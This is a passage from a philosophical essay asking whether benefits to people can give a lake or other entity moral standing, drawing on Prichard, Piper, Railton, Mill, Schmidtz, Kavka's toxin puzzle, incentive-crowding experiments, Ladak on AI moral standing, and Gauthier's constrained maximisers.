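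Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen show that the distinction is harder to draw than it looks. If respect for the lake makes people gentler, then the lake itself has the property that respect for it makes people gentler. Dismissing this property as artificial, because it merely mirrors a fact about the attitude, does not solve the problem. The demon's readiness to punish people is a real feature of the demon, and it still gives them the wrong kind of reason to admire him. The right reasons also cannot all come from a thing's internal properties, since final value can depend on outside facts such as a vase's rarity.

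On the test they prefer, the right kind of reason must both justify an attitude and be something for which people can hold it. A person's courage justifies admiring her, and it is also what people admire her for. By contrast, suppose a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure has final value, would be happier if he cared about his friend for the friend's own sake. His happiness may justify the caring, but he can't care about his friend on account of it. He has to care about his friend for qualities such as kindness or humour, or for what they have been through together. Similarly, Tribe's man respects trees only to acquire a respectful character. The character he wants is a reason for respecting trees, but it isn't a feature of trees that he could respect them for.

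Folke Tersman's counterexample is a demon who wants people to admire him precisely for his determination to punish them if they don't. The threat is now both the reason to admire him and what people are to admire him for, yet he is no more admirable than before. Justin D'Arms suggested a repair based on the concern characteristic of each attitude. To admire a feature is to see it as a strength, but the threat justifies admiration only because people want to avoid punishment. But "strength" may already be a term of value, which would make the analysis circular. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen ultimately doubt whether the problem has a solution.

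So the objection depends on verdicts about cases, and although nearly everyone shares those verdicts, there is no agreed rule that produces them. A defender of Tribe has some room to argue that standing is an exception, but not much, because regarding the lake as mattering partly involves believing that it matters. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that a good reason for a belief can serve as a premise for inferring it. A man can infer that it is raining from the fact that his cat has come in wet, but he can't infer that his troubles have a solution from the fact that life would be more bearable if he thought so. Nor can he infer that the lake matters from the fact that the town would be happier if everyone believed it.

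### Prichard on wanting to do one's duty

An older form of the worry concerns duty. Prichard (1912), in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, describes a person who finds his obligations irksome and asks why he should carry them out. On Prichard's reading, Plato, Butler and Mill all answered that doing so would make him happier. Prichard thinks this is no answer. Someone who learns that keeping his engagements is to his advantage will want to keep them, just as a sick man becomes willing to take a medicine when he hears it will cure him, but he has not learned that he ought to keep them. In "Duty and Interest" (in *Moral Writings*, 2002), Prichard adds that anyone who ties duty to interest must accept that people's only duty is to do what is to their advantage. Hurka (2014), in *Underivative Duty*, says that other philosophers of the period shared Prichard's most important views, but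 that he often stated them most forcefully.

Stone imagined readers asking "what is in it for 'us'?" On Prichard's view, any answer can only make them want to spare the lake, without showing that they ought to.

Prichard also rejects appeals to other people's good. He argues that if the badness of pain were the reason not to inflict it on others, it would equally be a reason not to inflict it on oneself, yet people call hurting oneself foolish, not wrong. And a man who asks why he ought to pay his debts does not find the reason in his creditor's material comfort. By the same reasoning, the fishermen's gains would not explain why the town owed anything to the lake.

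Prichard replaces these answers with direct recognition. A man may not see why he should give his neighbour a present until he remembers that the neighbour once did him a kindness. Once he has the facts, he sees the obligation, much as he sees that a three-sided figure must have three angles. Prichard therefore calls the demand for a proof of obligation illegitimate. An advocate for the lake could still tell the council facts it had overlooked, such as what the mill's waste does to the herons. But people who know all the facts about a lake still disagree about whether anyone owes it anything, and Prichard gives them no way to continue the discussion. Even the dog's case is unclear on his account, since he traces the duty not to hurt another's feelings to both parties being "men in one and the same world".

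### Piper on means that people can do without

Piper (1986), in *Instrumentalism, Objectivity, and Moral Justification*, criticises a broader strategy that she calls instrumentalism. It holds that a moral theory is justified if following it is the best means to an agent's final ends, whether or not those ends are selfish. She finds versions of it in Hobbes, Sidgwick, Rawls and David Gauthier, whose theory of morality as a bargain faces much the same complaint.

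Piper's example of a means that suits almost everyone is courtesy. It takes little effort, polite people get more help, and nobody knows in advance whose help they will need. But it also suits a man who collects political favours in order to ruin his enemies. The argument justifies courtesy to him without morally justifying it, and a philosopher who wants to exclude his ends must bring in some moral limits from the start. Giving one's money away has the opposite defect, because it may serve only the ends of people who already care about causes such as the Salvation Army. In her later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper points out that telling other people they ought to have such ends doesn't help. They will ask why, and if they are told that they ought to want to have them, they can ask why again.

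Clean water is like courtesy, since almost everyone in the town has a use for it, while the herons are more like the Salvation Army. But in both cases the lake is a means, and the same book argues that a means is always contingent and dispensable. A moral justification should establish what people must do whatever else they do, and no means can do that. The engineer's filtration plant, for example, made the lake unnecessary. Piper also asks what anyone could say against a person who doesn't share the ends in question. If the mill's owner lives far away and wants only money, the town can't even accuse him of choosing his means badly. To call his actions wrong, it needs a standard that doesn't depend on what he wants.

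Stone's change of outlook would be an indispensable means if humanity could not survive without it. Piper could reply that the reason to make the change would still apply only to those who want humanity to survive. But it is very demanding to require that reasons apply to people whatever they want. A follower of Hume would say that no reasons meet this standard, including the reason to keep a promise to a friend, so the lake would be no worse off than the friend. Piper's argument is most damaging to people who think that duties to other humans hold whatever anyone wants, and who hope to give the lake the same protection by pointing to its benefits.

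### Reasons to have an attitude and reasons to acquire it

Some philosophers deny that the demon's threat is a reason to admire him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem*, these sceptics think that people confuse reasons to desire something with reasons to get themselves to desire it. They can likewise say that the hope of heaven in Pascal's wager is a reason to try to believe in God, not a reason to believe. Parfit, who took this view, imagined knowing that someone would torture him the next day. He would be happier in the meantime if he wanted the torture, so it might be rational to make himself want it, but the desire would still be irrational.

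If the sceptics are right, much of Tribe's argument still holds. On their view, the benefits Tribe cites are reasons to do things that may lead people to respect a lake, but they are not reasons to respect it. People would have to find reasons to respect it while doing those things, as the guardian may have done.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object to scepticism with an example that Allan Gibbard, another sceptic, had used to defend it. Cleopatra orders an unjust execution. It makes sense for her courtier to be angry, but anger is dangerous. Gibbard says that it is rational for the courtier to be angry and also rational for him to want not to be. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, following an argument by D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, reply that a courtier who had every feeling he endorsed would be angry while wishing in vain that he were not. They find this hard to accept. The result is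 less strange in the case of the lake. It is easy enough to imagine a townsman who sees nothing in the lake to respect but wishes he did because he admires his neighbours' way of life. Ingmar Persson defends the sceptics by asking what response a reason directly justifies as the outcome of a piece of reasoning. On that approach, the thought that respect would improve his character leads the townsman only to want to respect the lake, or to try to.

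Pragmatists hold that benefits are real reasons for attitudes. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree, because the demon rewards the admiration itself and not the wish to have it. If an action's useful effects are reasons to perform it, they see no cause to treat attitudes differently. A pragmatist, unlike a sceptic, can therefore say that the townspeople may have most reason, all things considered, to regard the lake as mattering.

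It still does not follow that the lake matters. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen class such benefits as the wrong kind of reason, and a case they credit to Jonas Olson shows why. A demon will severely punish people if they favour something valuable. They have good reason not to favour it, but it is as valuable as before. Similarly, if a tyrant punished anyone who regarded slaves as people whom others can wrong, his subjects might have most reason to stop regarding them that way, but the slaves would not lose any of their standing. If a penalty can't take standing away, it is hard to see how a reward could create it.

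A third reply is that the objection concerns attitudes and beliefs, whereas granting standing is something people do. Benefits are as good a reason for passing a law that gives the lake a guardian as they are for building a bridge. This seems right, but the sceptic about rivers' standing in the original puzzle already agreed that people have good reason to behave as if rivers had it. Benefits can justify a policy that only requires officials to give the lake's interests a certain weight and enforce its claims. But if officials have to count those interests for the lake's own sake, the policy also requires an attitude, and the objection applies again. A well-justified policy could be enough to make it true that the lake has standing only if rules confer standing, as some theories hold.

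### Ladak on artificial intelligence

In *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, Ladak (2023) uses both kinds of reason in a single argument. Ladak asks when people should decide to take an AI's interests into account "for intrinsic reasons", and states in a footnote that the paper is neutral on whether such an AI has standing in a metaphysical sense.

Ladak begins with nine criteria for moral standing that other writers have proposed: sentience (the capacity for good or bad experiences), consciousness, cognition, life, carrying information, social relations, behaviour, potential, and membership of a class whose members typically have the relevant capacity. Ladak takes sentience to be sufficient and asks whether anything else is too. The test is whether an entity has interests that matter to it. David Chalmers's "Vulcans", who are conscious and have goals but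 never feel pleasure or pain, seem to pass. Ladak is less sure about Shelly Kagan's robots, which have complex plans but no consciousness. In Kagan's story, an Earth scientist is about to dissect a young robot when its mother begs him to stop. Kagan thinks the dissection would be horrendous because the robots are agents, but Ladak replies that the emotion of the scene makes it hard to tell what readers are reacting to.

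All these are reasons of the right kind, whether or not they succeed. If an AI has standing because it has interests that matter to it, it has that standing even when it is of no use to anyone.

Ladak also considers uncertainty about who should have standing. Suppose someone is 70 per cent confident that only sentient beings should have it and 30 per cent confident that some non-sentient AIs should too. She would gain a little by damaging one of these AIs. Ladak scores damaging it at +1 if the first view is right and −10 if the second is, and leaving it alone at −1 and 0. The expected value of damaging it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3, and that of leaving it alone is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.7, so she should leave it alone. With these scores, damaging it is the better choice only if her confidence in the second view falls below one in six.

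This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the AI has standing. The 30 per cent needs a separate justification, presumably from cases like the Vulcans. Someone certain that only sentient beings count would give the −10 no weight.

The first of Ladak's three strategic considerations is about persuasion. In a survey that asked people to rate the capacities of future AIs from 0 to 100, the average rating was 38.6 for emotions and 70.9 for cognition. Ladak suggests that advocates may make more progress by emphasizing cognition more. This advice is for people who already think that some AIs should have standing. An advocate who came to believe that cognition was sufficient for standing because the public found it easier to accept would be making the mistake that the demon case exposes.

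The second is that humans may one day share a social world with non-sentient AIs about as intelligent as themselves, and will need to cooperate with them. Each side would have to take the other's interests into account, which Ladak describes as treating each other "as if we have moral standing". The words "as if" are accurate, because the need to cooperate is an excellent reason to treat each other this way but would be just as good a reason if nothing mattered to the AIs.

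The third concerns AIs more powerful than humans. Drawing on Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, Ladak suggests that cooperating with these AIs' early predecessors may establish values and institutions that later protect humans and other sentient beings, so broader criteria for standing could serve humanity's long-run interest. The AIs are in something like the demon's position, since how they treat people may depend on how people regard them. The resemblance is incomplete because treating the AIs fairly might be enough to secure the benefit, and people can simply decide to do that.

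Ladak says that the strategic discussion is far from conclusive but gives further support for granting standing to some non-sentient AIs. This is true if granting standing means adopting rules that protect them. But the discussion doesn't support the claim that anyone could wrong such an AI, and once people have agreed to count the AI's interests for intrinsic reasons, strategic considerations can't be their reason for counting them. If humans later found a reliable way to switch off any AI that threatened them, the strategic reasons for protecting a Vulcan-like AI would become much weaker, but any claim it had because its goals mattered to it would be as strong as before.

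## How something adopted as a means can become an end

Even philosophers who deny that benefits are reasons to respect a lake allow that benefits can be reasons to do things that lead people to respect it. Tribe relied on this when he predicted that choices about nature would reshape people's values. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, gives the example of a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays below his best. A professional advises him to think less about his results and devote himself more to the game. He works at this for a long time, finds that he enjoys being absorbed in the play, and wins more often. He now plays tennis largely for its own sake.

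The change happens in three stages. The player sees that caring about tennis for its own sake would help him to win. He then does things that lead him to care about it in that way. Once he does, he plays without calculating. Railton insists that the player need not deceive himself at any stage. The player knows that he still likes to win, and he would have stopped trying to change if his game had got worse.

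Someone in the lake town could go through the same stages. She hears that looking after a lake makes people gentler, so she volunteers as its guardian. She spends years testing the water and counting herons' nests, and one morning she drags a tyre out of the reeds without a thought for her character. It is still unclear whether her original reason still guides her without her thinking about it, and whether her caring is any evidence that the lake matters.

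### The paradox of hedonism

The tennis player's difficulty has a more general form, which philosophers call the paradox of hedonism. A person whose only ultimate aim is his own greatest happiness may miss out on the friendships and commitments that make people happiest. He may notice that he is less happy than people who think less about their own happiness and do not treat their friends as means to it. Always having his aim in mind makes him worse at achieving it, although the aim itself is not contradictory.

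Railton responds by distinguishing subjective from objective hedonism. A subjective hedonist tries, whenever he can, to work out which act will make him happiest. An objective hedonist holds that people should do what would in fact make them happiest, even if that means not trying to work out what it is. A "sophisticated" hedonist aims at the happiest life open to him and thinks in whatever ways lead to it. If he sees that happy people tend to be loyal friends, he has to find out how to become one. Learning to look like one won't help, because merely seeming loyal is not what makes the people he envies happy.

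Whole societies may face the same problem, since a society of people who each pursue their own happiness might be less happy than a benevolent one. Tribe's argument has this form, which the lake can illustrate. Suppose that respect for the lake makes the townspeople more considerate neighbours, but only if it is sincere, and that this is worth 5 units a year to them. Together with the water and fish, this brings the clean lake's value to 15 units a year. The mill offers 12 units in nine years out of ten and 16 in the tenth.

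A town that decides each year by calculation has no sincere respect for the lake, so the lake is worth only 10 a year to it. It sells every year and receives 9 × 12 + 16 = 124 over the decade. A town that respects the lake refuses every year and gets 10 × 15 = 150, although it loses 1 by refusing in the tenth year. It would get 151 if it could respect the lake for nine years and sell in the tenth, but people who are waiting for a good enough offer do not have the sincere respect that adds the 5. A town that cares only about its own benefits can therefore have good reason to acquire an attitude that will sometimes make it turn down a benefit.

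### Mill on money and virtue

Mill gives an older account of how means become ends in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He holds that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, but admits that people also want money and virtue for their own sake. At first, he says, money is no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people want it for what it buys. They come to associate it with everything they enjoy, until many would rather have it than spend it. Their desire for money may keep growing while their other desires fade.

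Mill explains the love of virtue in the same way, and he welcomes it. He says that people who love money, power or fame often harm others, whereas nothing makes a person a greater blessing to others than a disinterested love of virtue. He adds that the state of mind most conducive to general happiness includes loving virtue even on occasions when it produces none of its usual good results. The benefits of loving virtue therefore give him a reason to want people to love it even when those results are missing.

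To reconcile this with his view that only happiness is desirable, Mill says that money and virtue become parts of a person's happiness, as music can be. G. E. Moore ridiculed the idea in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He objected that coins are not part of anyone's pleasant feelings, and that Mill had saved his theory only by pretending that a means to an end is part of that end. Mill has a partial answer. He says that possessing money makes the miser happy, and the pleasure of possessing it can be part of happiness even if the coins cannot. But the same answer would imply that a clean lake's value lies entirely in the guardian's pleasure.

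Moore's other charge, that Mill confuses what people desire with what is desirable, is more serious here. Association explains the miser's love of money as easily as a good person's love of virtue, and the miser is making a mistake. So if a guardian has come to love the lake by association, her love alone is no evidence that the lake deserves it.

Mill also describes how people who start doing something because they want a result can continue out of habit. He thinks good people need such habits, because others have to be able to depend on them and pleasure and pain are not reliable enough to keep them steady. But he says that what results from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". If a guardian kept testing the water out of habit long after anyone benefited, this would show only that her habit was strong.

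### Ends that people achieve by acquiring other ends

Association and habit can turn a means into an end without the person deciding that they should. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, argues that people can also choose their ultimate ends rationally, using only means-end reasoning. He opposes the Humean view that reasoning cannot assess ends, which Bertrand Russell restated in 1954.

Besides final and instrumental ends, philosophers recognise "constitutive" ones. If a man runs two miles because he wants some exercise, the run is a constitutive end, because running is a form of exercise, not a cause of it. Schmidtz adds a fourth kind, the "maieutic" end, which a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The name comes from Socrates's comparison of his teaching to midwifery.

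His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which. She decides on surgery, goes to medical school and comes to pursue surgery as an end in itself. She chose rationally, because her wish for a career was a good reason to choose surgery, but that wish is not her reason for pursuing surgery now.

A critic may reply that if Kate took up surgery to have a career, then that is also why she pursues it, and surgery was never more than a means. Schmidtz answers that the reason for choosing an end can differ from the reason for pursuing it, and that whether it does is a question about human psychology. In his own case, his love of writing may have helped him get a job at a research university, and he may have known it would when he began to cultivate it. He suggests that he could still want to write after he retires.

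The two cases also differ in what happens to the earlier end. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige and then lost interest in prestige, she would have no reason to go on. But her teenage aim of settling on a career is achieved when she settles on surgery, so she no longer has to pursue it, though she may still value having a career. Schmidtz compares the earlier end to a launching pad, which is left behind once it has served its purpose.

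In other cases, the original benefit still matters after the new end is adopted. Schmidtz mentions a person who would be healthier if he ate broccoli for the taste, and who has that reason to acquire the taste only as long as he cares about his health. Stone's argument from survival is similar, because each generation needs clean air and water. Tribe's uneasy readers are closer to Kate. If they want something to care about beyond their own wants, they have it once they care about the lake.

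However, Kate's case is not quite like that of the lake. Her teenage wish gave her a reason to choose some career, and law might have done as well. An adult who lacks anything to care about could likewise choose the lake or a rescued dog. More importantly, Kate pursues surgery for its own sake, yet nobody can wrong surgery. Schmidtz also describes people who want someone to love and gradually become devoted to a particular person. They can wrong that person, but they could have done so before they met. People can rationally acquire a final end in this way, but if they can wrong that end, it is for some reason other than their having adopted it.

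### Whether the original reason still governs

Kate's original reason drops out, but Railton describes agents who keep theirs in the background, by comparing two husbands. When a friend admires John's care for his wife, Anne, John says that people should help each other when they are well placed to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne might be hurt to hear this, because he doesn't seem to be acting for her sake. Juan, praised in the same way, says that he loves his wife, Linda, and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. He gives a broader justification only when the friend asks about needier people. He then says that the world is better for having marriages like theirs, and that people who try to save the world alone tend to burn out.

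Juan usually acts from love without asking whether his love does good. But his motives meet what Railton calls a counterfactual condition, since he would try to live differently if he stopped believing his life was morally defensible. The sophisticated hedonist meets a similar condition. He helps his friends for their sake, but he would live differently if his way of life were incompatible with the happiest life open to him.

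This may sound too conditional to be love for Linda's own sake. Railton replies that a commitment can be real even if something could override it. Otherwise nobody could be committed to both a spouse and a child, since at least one commitment would be overridden when the two conflicted. Juan still loves Linda for her own sake because her needs give him reasons to act without his having to connect them to some other aim.

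Juan doesn't check the condition every week either. He and Linda work in different cities and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip. Suppose he knows that the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton, who judges acts by their results, says that Juan acts wrongly. But if Juan were the kind of man who would stay at home and send the money, he would be less devoted to Linda. He might also have become more cynical and self-centred, and done less good over his life. Juan should therefore have a character that sometimes leads him to do the wrong thing knowingly, just as the town does better with an attitude that makes it refuse the mill's 16.

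The usefulness test gives a mixed result for Juan. His love for Linda survives a weekend when it does less good than a cheque would. But if loving her stopped doing good altogether, or if another way of life did much more, he would try to change. Now suppose the mill offers 16 every year. A town with motives like Juan's would refuse at first. Once it saw that its respect for the lake was costing it 1 every year, it would try to lose that respect, perhaps by ending the school visits and leaving the guardian's post empty. Until then, that respect would be sincere but would fail the test.

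Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object to this governing condition. They argue that moving the calculation out of Juan's motives does not help, because the conditions under which people would keep a relationship partly determine what kind of relationship it is. Railton partly anticipated this objection. He says that a critic must show that Juan's particular condition would ruin the marriage, and he points out that the condition comes from Juan's moral character, which is the kind of thing people commit themselves to in a spouse. That is a reasonable defence of Juan, but a weaker one of a man who would leave if he stopped being happy, and Railton leaves open whether commitments of that sort belong in the happiest lives. A town that would give up the lake when respecting it stopped benefiting the town is more like that man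 than like Juan.

Juan's devotion to Linda is conditional, but her moral standing doesn't depend on it. If he left her, he would still owe her honesty and a fair share of the savings. The lake may lack this protection, because if its standing came only from the town's respect, the town would owe it nothing once that respect was gone.

### Theories that people would do better not to believe

People may have reason to drop the condition itself. Railton concedes that the happiest people may be those who reject every form of hedonism and would knowingly choose a less happy life for the sake of something else. A hedonist who believed this would have a hedonistic reason to stop being a hedonist. If the town is in the same position, it will get the full 5 a year only if it stops caring whether respecting the lake benefits the town. It would then keep respecting the lake even if the mill offered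 16 for ever.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called a theory "self-effacing" if it implies that people ought to believe some other theory instead. He denied that this shows the theory is false. Railton makes the same point by imagining an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people fail to reason as Kantians. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase their own theory from human memory. But consequentialism could still be true, because what makes a theory true is different from what makes it wise to accept.

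That distinction defends consequentialism, but it makes it harder to argue from benefits to the lake's standing. Suppose that only benefits to people matter, and that people benefit most if they believe the lake has claims of its own and forget why they came to believe it. They then have excellent reason to acquire the belief. Once they have it, they will keep it even if every benefit disappears, because they will have forgotten that they adopted it for the benefits. But the belief is false if only benefits to people matter, so an attitude can be useful even though its object has no standing.

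### Williams's two complaints

Bernard Williams objected both to what such agents think and to what must be kept from others. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he discusses a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man thinks both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, Williams says, he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. Likewise, the guardian would have one thought too many if she pulled the tyre out of the reeds both because it was fouling the lake and because looking after lakes makes people gentler.

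The complaint doesn't apply to Juan if it concerns only what he thinks when Linda needs him. But it may apply if Cocking and Oakley are right, because the extra thought would still determine whether he stayed with her. *The Alienation Objection*, an online essay on utilitarianism, describes a reply other than Railton's, called the subsumption strategy. It holds that direct concern for a particular person can be part of a utilitarian's motive. Someone who wants everyone's life to go well already wants Linda's life to go well, and can want it for her sake.

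This answer works for Linda because her welfare already counts. It also works for the herons if their welfare counts. To use it for the lake, an advocate would first have to show that the lake has a welfare that counts.

Williams also objects to secrecy. He used the term "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, for an arrangement in which an elite knows that benefits justify the moral rules while everyone else believes in the rules for other reasons. In his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, which Railton discusses, he also held that consequentialism is in serious trouble if its supporters must stop using it to make decisions in important parts of life.

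Suppose a council has its schools teach that a lake can be wronged, and records in its private minutes that the lesson reduces vandalism. A pupil who found the minutes could fairly say that the council had manipulated her. She would also wonder whether there was ever any other reason for what she had learned.

Railton rejects the requirement that people always be able to teach a true moral theory openly without violating it. He thinks it begs the question, because it exempts the teaching of moral theories from judgement by results. He also doesn't think openness guarantees decency, since a demon could make people manipulate one another more as they followed Kant more closely. Even if he is right, the pupil still doesn't know whether the lake matters, because a fall in vandalism has no bearing on that.

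A town could avoid secrecy by being open about its reasons, as Tribe was when he published his argument. The tennis player, too, always knows that his devotion helps him win. But his devotion doesn't include any belief about what he owes to tennis, so knowing where it came from can't undermine such a belief. Respect for the lake as something that people can wrong does include a belief about what they owe it. A town that knows its reasons might therefore become fond of its lake but find it much harder to acquire this respect. Frankel's doubt about adopting a faith because society needs one applies to the respect but not to the fondness.

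### Why people cannot form an attitude just because it pays

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) gives the best-known example of an attitude that is hard to produce by paying for it. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if a brain scanner shows that, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You will have the money hours before you are due to drink, and you may then change your mind. The contract forbids tricks such as hypnosis, or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

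In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you win a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. By tomorrow afternoon you will already have the million or you won't, so drinking will gain you nothing and make you ill. If you know at midnight that you will have no reason to drink, you can't intend to do it, and if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. The money gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. He compares this with belief, which people also cannot adopt at will, because their evidence limits what they can believe.

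If a foundation offered a town a yearly payment for sincerely respecting its lake, and sent an inspector with a scanner at midnight to check, the townspeople could want to respect the lake and resolve to treat it well. But wanting the money would not make them respect it.

Philosophers disagree about why the intention is impossible to form, and a few think it is possible. David Gauthier, whose theory of agreement relies on a related idea about choosing one's dispositions, thinks that a person who formed the intention would have a reason to carry it out. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, agrees that the intention is impossible to form but doubts the usual explanation, which is that people can form intentions only for reasons that favour the intended act. A person may instead decide now which of two things to do later just to stop thinking about the question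 and return to urgent work.

Rudy-Hiller bases his own explanation on Ted, a character invented by Alfred Mele. A curse makes Ted drink any vial of toxin he meets, and he can affect only whether he drinks it intentionally. His intentions last unless he finds a sufficient reason to drop them. Ted can win the million because he knows that if he forms the intention tonight, he will have no reason to drop it tomorrow. Although nothing justifies his drinking, he will have a motive that explains it, and Rudy-Hiller thinks the rest of us lack such a motive. On his principle, a person cannot intend to do something later if she believes she will then have no motive that could explain her doing it intentionally.

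The townspeople cannot sincerely resolve tonight to refuse a future offer of 16 if they expect that nothing will move them to refuse it. After twenty years of looking after the lake, they may well expect affection or habit to move them. So the toxin puzzle rules out acquiring such attitudes simply by deciding to have them, but not by the tennis player's method, which takes time and practice. His method also worked because he could find much to enjoy in tennis, whereas someone who spent a year with a vial of toxin would find nothing to like in it. Whether the method works on the lake depends on what people find there. Ted's case also shows that something can move a person to act without justifying the act.

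### What the origin of a concern settles

A concern adopted for advantage may no longer be about advantage, though some critics will suspect that it still is. We can tell by looking at what the person now pays attention to and what would satisfy her. Suppose a guardian began looking after a lake to improve her character. If she turns down a rescued dog that would improve her character just as much, because it would not help the reeds, she is no longer looking after the lake for her character's sake.

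Even if an old motive is still at work, it may not be the only one. Railton describes Ned, who has expensive tastes and children nearing college age. Everything Ned does at work is meant to maximise his income, but he may also be doing it for his children's sake. Similarly, the guardian can be pleased that her work makes her gentler and still do it for the lake's sake.

This reply rebuts an easy dismissal of the guardian's respect, but it cannot justify that respect. If the townspeople had spent the same twenty years polishing an old steam engine, they might have come to love it, turned down a good price for the scrap, and never thought about what the polishing did for them. Yet few people would say that a later council wronged the engine by melting it down. The engine and the lake have the same history of care, so if people can wrong only the lake, some other difference between them must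 explain why. The guardian may have discovered that difference while counting nests, or there may be no such difference.

### Experiments on payment and moral motives

It is a question for psychology how often people who first value something for its advantages come to value it for its own sake. The best-known experiments study the opposite process, in which appeals to advantage weaken a moral motive. Tribe feared something similar when he predicted that talk of wants would erode obligation.

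In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied parents who arrived late to collect their children from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness and the other four did not. Late arrivals at the six centres about doubled, and they did not fall when the centres dropped the fine about three months later. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to the teachers and now felt that they were buying extra time. Another is that parents learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them, in which case their sense of obligation need not have changed.

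Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed about 300 residents of a Swiss community that was a possible site for a nuclear waste repository (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997). Just over half said they would accept it. When the interviewers asked the same people to suppose that the national parliament had decided to compensate residents, only about a quarter said yes. The offer seems to have displaced a sense of civic duty, though these were survey answers and nobody received any money.

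Laurel Evans and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of an advocate at a public hearing. In *Self-interest and pro-environmental behaviour* (2013), they gave people information about car-sharing and then observed whether they recycled. People who read about its environmental benefits recycled more than a control group. People who read that it saves money did not, and in a second experiment neither did people who read both. The financial reasons did not reduce recycling below the control group's level, but adding them to the environmental reasons seems to have cancelled the effect of the environmental ones. This should worry an advocate who brings every available argument to the council.

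In a 2012 review of 50 experiments, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes found that incentives often weakened people's concern for others but sometimes, though apparently less often, strengthened it.

These studies test motivation, not the granting of standing. The Haifa parents already knew that they could wrong a teacher by keeping her late, and nobody asked the Swiss residents to grant standing to a new kind of being. The experiments also measured changes over minutes or months, while a guardian's respect might take twenty years to grow. And in Haifa and Switzerland the researchers added money to an existing moral motive, whereas the tennis player began with a self-interested motive and then developed a second motive. The results therefore give some support to Tribe's fear that appeals to advantage erode obligation, but they provide little evidence about his hope that people who start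 from advantage can get beyond it.

Researchers could test that hope better by following people who live beside a river, starting before a legislature gives the river rights and continuing for many years afterwards. They could compare these people with others who live beside a similar river without rights, and ask both groups whether they would let their river die if they could get everything it does for them some other way.

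## Standing as the product of mutually beneficial agreement

A contract theorist can say that people have standing because they are parties to rules that each of them has reason to accept, not because of the guardian's feelings. To wrong someone is then to break those rules to her disadvantage. David Gauthier gave the most exact version of this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He assumed that reasoning cannot assess people's ends and that people might care only about their own. He tried to show that even such people have reason to deal fairly with one another when cheating would benefit them. If he was right, claim 2 of the original puzzle is at least partly false, because something that people accept for its benefits can still bind them when breaking it would benefit them more.

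### Constrained maximisers

Suppose a second town stands on the far shore of the lake. Each town must decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to treat its sewage or pipe it into the water. Each most prefers to pollute while the other pays for treatment. A town gets 1 in that case, 2/3 if both treat their sewage, 1/3 if neither does, and 0 if it treats its sewage while the other pollutes. Whatever the other town does, a town gains 1/3 by polluting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if each town does what is best for itself, both will pollute and get 1/3, although both could have had 2/3.

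Gauthier calls an agent who always picks the best available act a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser keeps to a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement with anyone she expects to do the same, even when she would get more by cheating. If she expects the other party to cheat, she does what is best for herself. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximisers get a payoff of 2/3 each, while a straightforward maximiser never gets more than 1/3 because nobody will cooperate with him. Someone who cares only about her own ends would then do better to become a constrained maximiser.

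Gauthier assumes that real people are only "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. In his calculation, an agent gets 1 for exploiting another, u'' for mutual cooperation, u' for mutual defection, and 0 for being exploited. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for a constrained maximiser, while he recognises her disposition and exploits her. All other meetings end in mutual defection.

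A constrained maximiser can count on u' as a starting point. With probability rp she meets another of her kind and they cooperate, which gains her u'' − u'. With probability (1 − r)q she meets a straightforward maximiser who exploits her, and she loses the u'. She therefore expects

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A straightforward maximiser also starts from u', and with probability rq he exploits somebody and gains 1 − u'. He expects

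u' + rq(1 − u').

The first sum is larger than the second if rp(u'' − u') is greater than rq(1 − u') + (1 − r)qu'. Dividing both sides by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second represents the risk of meeting an exploiter, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer. With the two towns' payoffs and a population divided equally, the terms are 2 and 1, so p must exceed 3q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, a constrained maximiser expects 0.45 and a straightforward one 0.40. If q rises to 0.4, the straightforward maximiser does better, expecting about 0.47 against about 0.42. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, p must exceed 11q. A single constrained maximiser among exploiters gains nothing from her disposition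 and loses whenever one of them fools her.

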